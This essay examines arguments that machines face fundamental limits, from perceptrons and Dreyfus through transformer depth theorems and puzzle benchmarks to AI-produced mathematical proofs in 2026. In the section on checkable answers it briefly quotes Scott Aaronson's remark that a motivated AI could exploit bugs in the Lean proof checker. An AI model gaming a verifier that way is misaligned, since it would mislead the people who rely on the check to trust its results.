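The clearest example of a real limit that people applied too widely is the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. Its main part is a threshold unit, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold θ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and that the unit should output 1 when one or the other input is 1 but not both. Then four inequalities have to hold:

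- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle inequalities gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so the last inequality must be false. No weights will work, however long anyone trains the unit.

Two layers are enough to solve the problem. In the first layer, unit *A* outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and unit *B* outputs 1 only if both are. Both are threshold units with weights of 1, and their thresholds are 1 for *A* and 2 for *B*. A third unit outputs 1 if *A* − *B* is at least 1. When exactly one input is 1, *A* outputs 1 and *B* outputs 0, so the third unit outputs 1. When both inputs are 1 or both are 0, *A* and *B* have the same output, so the third unit outputs 0.

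In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results about machines that look at a picture through many detectors and combine the detectors' outputs with a single threshold unit. Each detector can compute any function of the points it is connected to. Such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, the detectors need connections to more points as the picture gets bigger.

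These theorems are still true, but they don't apply to networks with more layers. Researchers knew in 1969 that such networks could compute more, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their "intuitive judgment", adding layers would be sterile, and they called testing this an important research problem. Many readers treated the guess as a theorem. Interest in neural networks then fell sharply, although historians disagree about how much the book contributed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for calculating how much each weight contributes to a network's errors. This let researchers train networks with several layers.

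The perceptron theorems are about as strong as evidence of a limit can be, since they rule out every possible setting of the weights. But they supported no conclusion about neural networks in general, let alone about all machines. If anything, they helped engineers by showing which feature of the design had to change.

### Dreyfus and programs that follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus offered an explanation of why the AI programs of the 1960s kept disappointing people. Those programs stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. In his 1965 report *Alchemy and AI* and his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that human experts mostly don't work like this. On his account, bodily skill, needs and culture let an experienced driver see at once what matters in a situation, without searching through a list of possibilities.

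Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. The quick success that Herbert Simon and other leading researchers had promised didn't come. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that researchers have since learned that symbolic reasoning works well only in narrow, closed domains such as chess, where someone can specify all the rules, and quickly goes wrong on real-world problems. AI researchers ridiculed Dreyfus in the 1960s, but by the early 1990s many of them had come to agree with several of his opinions.

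Dreyfus's argument is much weaker when applied to all computers. He held that AI could succeed only if at least one of four assumptions was true, including that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information and that all knowledge can be expressed formally. If the assumption about knowledge means that somebody has to write the knowledge down as rules, language models are a counterexample. If it means only that some computation could produce the behaviour, Dreyfus hadn't shown that it was false.

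Turing distinguished "rules of conduct", such as stopping at a red light, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that apply to people's bodies. He agreed that no list of rules of conduct could cover every situation, since the red and green lights might come on together. But he pointed out that people could still obey laws of behaviour without knowing what they are, and that failing to find such laws did not show that there were none. To illustrate this, he described a small program he had written that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its response to a new number.

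Dreyfus's readers also overstated his claims. In 1965 he reported that no computer could yet play decent chess, which was true, since a ten-year-old had recently beaten the leading program. When a better program beat Dreyfus, his critics celebrated, and he complained that he had never said a computer couldn't play chess. But the title of his book *What Computers Can't Do* encourages that reading, and he called the 1992 edition *What Computers* Still *Can't Do*. There he argued that a neural network would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Language models have neither, yet they generalise well enough to discuss a poem that was not in their training data. His argument may hold up better for physical skills.

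In 2007 Dreyfus said that he had won and the other side had given up. He had won the argument about hand-written rules. But by 2012, neural networks had learned to label photographs well, and researchers had started developing the methods that led to today's language models.

### How many steps a transformer can take

Researchers have found limits like the perceptron's in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. To produce each word or word fragment, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, perhaps a hundred, however long the input is. This restricts how many operations it can carry out one after another. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, if a transformer stores its numbers with realistic precision, a reasonably sized network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can do anything the transformer can do in a single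 pass.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, into any order each time, and writes down every shuffle. The obvious way to find the final order is to work through the shuffles in turn. If a standard conjecture about threshold networks is right, no transformer can find the final order in one pass for lists of every length, because its number of layers is fixed and a long enough list will always require more computation than those layers can do.

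The restriction goes away if the model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle. It then reads its notes and starts a new pass for each step, so the number of operations grows with the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, with enough intermediate steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The extra steps remove a limit on the transformer, as the second layer did for the perceptron. But both sets of results are about what a model could do with some setting of its weights, and training may not find that setting.

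Experiments show how much the written steps matter in practice. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to look up a series of words and keep a running total. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps. R1, the version trained to reason in writing, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. The theorem doesn't explain the failure at four steps, since a fixed number of layers can in principle add up a long list of numbers. But someone who tested only DeepSeek-V3 could easily have concluded that language models can't follow a simple procedure.

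### The Illusion of Thinking

In the best-known recent attempt to find such a limit, *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that already wrote out their reasoning. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. Most experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without written reasoning, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move.

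On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as models with it, or better. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones accuracy fell to nearly zero either way. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference. Claude made around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet went wrong by about the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", though they acknowledged that their puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

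Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, drew a broader conclusion from the results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that even the newest reasoning models couldn't reason reliably beyond their training data. His claim concerns only one kind of system. A program of about ten lines can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a language model's failure at the puzzle doesn't show a limit on machines in general.

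*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the models' failures to the design of the experiments. The original tests included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that the models cut their answers short to avoid printing thousands of moves. When he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials.

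Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles but replied that models had already failed on the three-pair puzzle, which is solvable. They also noted that with eight disks the first mistake came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before the models reached their output limit. They rejected the use of programs because they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. That is reasonable to test, but it makes the result less relevant to what AI systems can do, since people now routinely let models write and run code.

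Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that both sides were partly right. They let Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but it still struggled at around eight disks. However, it solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work, so the difficulty didn't come from the puzzle's size.

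A sudden collapse also doesn't need a barrier to explain it. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves without a mistake with probability *p*ᵐ. The number of moves roughly doubles with each disk, so even a small, constant error rate produces a steep fall:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
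|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Making a tenth as many mistakes delays the collapse by only about three disks, so a large improvement can look like no progress. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a buildup of small random errors fits the collapse on a version of the puzzle with shuffled labels, which prevented models from reciting a memorised solution. But the errors aren't always independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in view, unless they wrote out their reasoning.

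If small errors are the problem, catching them should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a model for one move at a time, discarded badly formed answers, and repeated the question until one answer led by a set number of votes. If each answer is right 99 percent of the time and there is one rival wrong answer, a three-vote lead gives about a 34 percent chance of finishing the puzzle, and a four-vote lead gives about 99 percent. They didn't need the best models available at the time. But people had divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy, so the result shows reliable execution rather than planning.

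Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in Checker Jumping, where a few hard steps caused most of the errors. Different models mostly failed at different steps, which suggests the difficulty came from the models rather than the puzzle. When a model's answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had it work out several moves ahead and compared the results. With this help and the solution strategy, GPT-5.2 solved 80 percent of puzzles with 17 counters on each side, which take 323 moves. In the 2025 study, the models' accuracy had collapsed on puzzles that take 24 moves.

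Without such help, later models still fail when the puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They reason that a system which really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden fall suggests pattern matching. The table above shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would also probably slip somewhere in a thousand moves, and that wouldn't show that people can't reason.

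Another test, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts models in small games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1 percent. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says the previous record was 7.8 percent and that the test's creators attribute the gain to better reasoning. Most of the test is still unsolved, but someone who took the scores below 1 percent as a limit of language models would have been wrong within about four months.

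### Moravec's paradox

While these arguments start from a particular system, the roboticist Hans Moravec tried to explain which skills are hard for machines. In 1988 he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of computers that could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

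Moravec's explanation was evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve animals' sight and movement, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He inferred that seeing and walking feel easy only because our brains are so good at them, and that abstract reasoning isn't very hard in itself. If he was right, engineers should find the oldest skills hardest to copy. We could then predict the order in which machines will acquire skills, but this is no reason to think they will never acquire the oldest ones, which evolved without a designer.

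AI as Normal Technology disputes even the order of difficulty that Moravec's paradox describes. Narayanan points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find these less interesting, so they mostly discuss tasks on which people and machines differ, and that sample will seem to confirm the paradox. He also notes that people used to cite computer vision as a skill that was hard for computers, until neural networks improved dramatically at it around 2012. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers mainly lacked the computing power to make them work.

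Narayanan suggests that the availability of feedback may matter more. A chess program can play millions of games and immediately learn who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments as quickly or accurately. This explanation fits recent progress better than the evolutionary one does. Language models have advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Narayanan wrote in early 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved. AI has since proved several famous conjectures, but this weakens his example more than his explanation, because mathematics is the science in which results are easiest to check.

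People now apply the paradox most often to robots. Driving was once a standard example of a skill machines would struggle with. Companies spent more than 15 years testing self-driving cars on public roads, and Narayanan writes that the cars are now on the road and much safer than human drivers. Housework has taken longer. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, but it still made frequent mistakes. That October the company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at about $20,000, and planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. At the end of 2025, robots could do some chores in unfamiliar homes but couldn't run a household unsupervised. They may have improved considerably in 2026.

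Evolution may be part of the reason, but there are more ordinary ones. Developers could train language models on a huge body of existing text, but there was no comparable record of what hands feel and do when they wash a glass. Robots also learn more slowly because they have to practise in real time, and a failed attempt can break the glass. Companies can reduce these obstacles with simulation, more robots and recordings of people at work. Dexterity therefore looks like a hard problem that people started working on late, and there is no known reason why every future robot should fail at it.

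### Why some researchers think present methods will fall short

Many researchers doubt that the methods behind language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a panel report published in March 2025. About 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question was only about scaling up those approaches, so the answers aren't evidence that any respondent thought AGI impossible. The survey also predates the AI proofs of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds.

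Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known doubters. He argues that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the largest language models get from text. He wants to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen, and that use those predictions to plan their actions.

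LeCun has also argued that errors must build up as a language model writes, because each new fragment of text might make the answer wrong. Sinha and colleagues make the same simplifying assumptions, a constant error rate and no self-correction, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps if *p* is 0.99 and 693 if it is 0.999, so small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better. The argument about physical knowledge is harder to answer, and the slow progress of household robots gives it some support.

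Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), raised a different objection in a 2025 interview. He said that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has goals and learns from the results of its actions. He also objected that the models don't keep learning from experience during use. An employee who forgot each day's lessons overnight would be hard to train for many jobs, however much she had read beforehand. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming, which partly addresses Sutton's objections, but most of this learning stops before the model is released.

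LeCun and Sutton both expect machines to surpass people eventually, and each is working on methods he thinks will achieve this. Someone who quotes them to argue that no machine will ever have some human skill makes the same mistake as the readers of *Perceptrons*, who took the limits of one design for the limits of all designs.

LeCun's and Sutton's claims about present methods could well be right, but they need a clearer boundary. Suppose that in 2032 a system that combines a transformer trained on text with video prediction, a lasting memory and constant practice in the real world reaches human level. LeCun and Sutton could say that it succeeded because of what developers had added, while others could say that language models had simply kept improving. To prevent that dispute, LeCun and Sutton would have to say now which changes would make a system count as a new method, and name a task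 that systems without those changes will still be unable to do on a given date.

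## Mathematical research as a test case

Sceptics and forecasters made predictions about AI in research mathematics, and events in 2026 tested many of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) gave one of the most careful arguments for a limit. They argued that settling open mathematical questions would remain hard for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans".

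### Why finding proofs is hard in general

Dean and Naibo treat the search for proofs as the yes-or-no problem of whether a mathematical statement follows from given axioms. They argue that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics, that the difficulty of the yes-or-no problem is a fair measure of how hard it is to find proofs, and that no computer anyone can build will solve the problem in general. They conclude that AI won't make finding proofs substantially easier. They give no date, so this is a fixed prediction.

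The claim about computers rests on a theorem from the 1930s. If a set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and implies nothing false about which programs stop, no program can correctly tell, for every statement, whether it has a proof. The reason is as follows:

1. Suppose that a program *D* could do this.
2. Take any program *P*, and ask *D* whether the statement "*P* eventually stops" has a proof.
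3. If *P* does stop, the statement has a proof, because a complete record of the run can serve as one.
4. If *P* never stops, the statement is false, so it has no proof.
5. *D*'s answer therefore reveals whether *P* stops. Since *P* could be any program, *D* would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

A computer can still list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one, so it will eventually find a proof if there is one. If there isn't, it will search forever, and nobody watching can tell whether it is about to find one.

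Problems in simpler kinds of mathematics can also take too long to solve in practice. A program can decide every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that any such program takes more than 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps.

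Computers had settled some open questions by 2024, and Dean and Naibo examined three cases. In 1996 a program solved a problem about the axioms of logic that dated from the 1930s. In 2016 another program settled whether you can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same colour. You can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes. The third case was FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote small programs that built sets of points with no three evenly spaced in a line. After about 2.5 million attempts, it found a set of 512 points in a space where the largest known set had 496.

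Dean and Naibo argued that all three successes came from *brute force*, or generating candidates and testing them one after another. They also argued that the statements had *low logical complexity*. Roughly, each statement asserts that some finite object exists, so producing the object proves it.

### Finding an example and proving a universal statement

Anyone can prove that a suitable set of 512 points exists by presenting one. One exception can refute a universal statement, such as one about all whole numbers, but checking cases can't prove it. The claim that no machine will ever do something is also universal. Many famous open problems were universal statements, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

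The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Around a large number *x*, roughly one number in ln(*x*) is prime, which gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to *n*. If the hypothesis is true, the real count never differs from the estimate by much more than √*n*. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, a function that encodes the primes: all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that has to hold for every whole number *n* from 1 upwards:

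> σ(*n*) ≤ *Hₙ* + e^(*Hₙ*) ln(*Hₙ*)

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and *Hₙ* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A computer could have refuted the Riemann hypothesis by finding one *n* for which the inequality fails, but it couldn't have proved the hypothesis by checking numbers.

Dean and Naibo inferred that brute force could not directly prove such statements. They did not rule out that automated methods would one day settle a famous open problem, but thought this "may still be a long way off".

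Dean and Naibo's argument has a gap, which they partly acknowledge. A proof of a universal statement is a finite object, so "the Riemann hypothesis has a proof" asserts that something exists, and a computer can check a proof once somebody has written it down. They reply that searching for such proofs would be very challenging. This is true of blind search, since an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 symbols. But mathematicians don't search blindly, and no theorem about the general problem shows how selectively a machine could search. Dean and Naibo also grant that the questions mathematicians choose to work on might be easier than arbitrary ones. The Ingenia theorem has a similar gap because it is also about a general problem rather than the cases people care about.

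### What forecasters expected

The historical record suggested that famous mathematical problems would be solved slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years of being proposed, and half of the rest within another 100. At that rate, each open problem has about a 0.7 percent chance of being resolved in a given year. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure.

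In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 on their own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying that he gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, which is a good bet only for someone who puts the chance of AI succeeding below 25 percent. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) adds that the papers must be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI gets no detailed mathematical guidance and at most $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Few claims about the limits of AI specify the system, task, standard, cost and date so fully.

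Later in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts' forecasts about AI, asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year.

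By February 2026, Litt expected to lose his bet. He wrote that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone those about to appear. He doubted that any part of mathematical research was "intrinsically inaccessible to models", but said it was still unclear how well they could do less rigorous work, such as discovering analogies.

As late as July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s. Just before the proof appeared in November, the forecast was around 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so people who were following events probably expected a resolution sooner than 2035. He doesn't think they expected one anywhere near 2026, though. When somebody asked Claude, Anthropic's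 AI model, for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent.

### What happened in 2026

The first major results of the year were counterexamples. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found using Claude. According to that conjecture, if a map made of polynomials passes a certain test, other polynomials can always reverse it. Alpöge's map passes the test but can't be reversed. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the problem dated from 1939 and that mathematicians had verified the counterexample by the next morning. The result fitted Dean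 and Naibo's account well, because the counterexample was a finite object that anyone could check.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had been given. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. OpenAI has withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. One manuscript proves that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer parts of the region where they could lie, leaving only the middle three quarters. Another proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. With this second proof, the model added to the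 family of undecidability theorems on which Dean and Naibo had relied.

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that people claim such proofs every year and are almost always wrong. But this one came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the next day after checking four things:

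- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted it, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to matter.

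Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about how many operations calculations require. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products, but a shortcut lets computers find the determinant of an *n* × *n* table in about *n*³ operations. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The AI systems had to rule out every possible shortcut, which no single example could do. Both proofs have versions in Lean.

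A raw count of solved problems can mislead, because some problems stay open mainly for lack of attention. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. In some of those cases, somebody had only rediscovered an old solution. To account for importance, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. At the rate AI Impacts found, about a third of a problem would be resolved in six months.

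This method measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't the same as its difficulty, and AI companies have an obvious reason to try famous problems first. But that can't explain such a large change. djbinder also found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success doesn't come mainly from problems that a counterexample can settle.

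### What the results refute

The results of 2026 refute Dean and Naibo's expectation that AI would continue to settle only statements of low logical complexity. The Riemann hypothesis, which they gave as an example of a harder problem, was settled about two years after they wrote. Their conclusion that AI would not make finding proofs substantially easier is also hard to accept, at least for the questions mathematicians discuss most.

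Brute force doesn't seem to explain the results either. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took 1 to 20 million tokens. If a 50-page paper takes about 50,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 to 400 drafts, whereas FunSearch needed millions of attempts to improve one record. Dean and Naibo contrasted brute force with the use of ideas from apparently unrelated fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says OpenAI's model did the latter when it used a favourite trick of his, a construction from ergodic theory, in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart.

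Mathematicians also generate ideas and discard the ones that fail, so calling the model's work brute force for that reason would not distinguish it from theirs. A better objection is that outsiders can't see much of what the model tried. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

The undecidability theorem still holds, so however good AI becomes, no program will correctly decide every mathematical statement, and there will always be open questions. But the theorem doesn't show that people can do something machines can't, since nobody has shown that people can decide every statement either. Dean and Naibo argued only that the task is hard for any computing system, and machines could still be much better at it than people. The mistake was to infer from the difficulty of the general problem that the problems people work on are also hard.

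### How much of the Riemann proof was human

The Riemann proof doesn't refute the claim that no machine will prove a famous conjecture unaided. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that he thought of combining two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the right analogous situation for the real problem. He gives Claude most of the credit for what followed, writing that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results and ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks. He and Claude had already spent months working on other mathematics.

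It is unclear whether Claude could have found the proof from the problem statement alone. The same expert was behind the Jacobian counterexample, which suggests that his skill mattered, though he had access to models that most mathematicians didn't. Either way, the LEAP panel's condition has been met, because "substantially help" covers any role from capable assistant to sole author.

The October results are better evidence for assessing claims about unaided machines. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. People still chose the problems and built the system, but they didn't supply the ideas for each proof. The results also cost an estimated $100 to $1,000 each, far less than Litt's bet allows. The result about the zeta function, perhaps the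 most impressive of those in number theory, did not come from this standard procedure, so its cost and the amount of human help are less clear. The outcome of the bet depends on whether Litt thinks any paper produced within its rules is good enough.

### The problems without reported progress

OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6 percent of the problems it was given and made no reported progress on about nine in ten. These results are less impressive than the headlines suggest, but they aren't much evidence of a limit, because the problems were open research questions. An expert who spent an afternoon on each would probably solve almost none of them.

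The success rate also depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45 percent. Adamczewski and Bloom found a much lower rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five AI models a budget of $300 for each of 68 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, and the models had to write their proofs in Lean without human help. Other people had been using AI on Erdős's problems for months by then, so those still open were probably harder than average.

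Adamczewski and Bloom's test is valuable because it reports every failure. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complains that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often don't disclose how much a success cost or how much experts helped. Without that information, a list of successes might show only that some famous problems happen to suit machines. This doubt applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

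### The advantage of checkable answers

A computer can check a finished proof, so people can discard a model's failed attempts. The Riemann proof refutes the claim that systems built around language models can't produce long, correct arguments that were absent from their training data. But it shows less about the models themselves, because much of the system's reliability came from the checker.

Checking isn't perfect even in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could almost certainly exploit such flaws. But he adds in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had failed.

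Other parts of mathematical research are much harder to check. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions are worth studying. In his February statement, Litt asked whether a language model could ask the right question or invent a concept as fruitful as the *scheme*, which transformed geometry in the 1960s. He admitted that this was a very high bar and wondered whether he could meet it himself. The October results don't settle the matter. Leech and colleagues note that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which isn't the invention of a new field.

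### A proof that nobody has read

Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no paper with his code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet know why.

Whether the proof matches what mathematicians do depends on which part of their work is meant. If the task is to establish whether a statement is true, Alpöge and Claude succeeded where everyone else had failed for 167 years. But mathematicians also want to understand their results. Aaronson expects that they will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argues that this understanding would also be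 useful, because people who understood the new ideas in the October papers could use them to do all sorts of other things.

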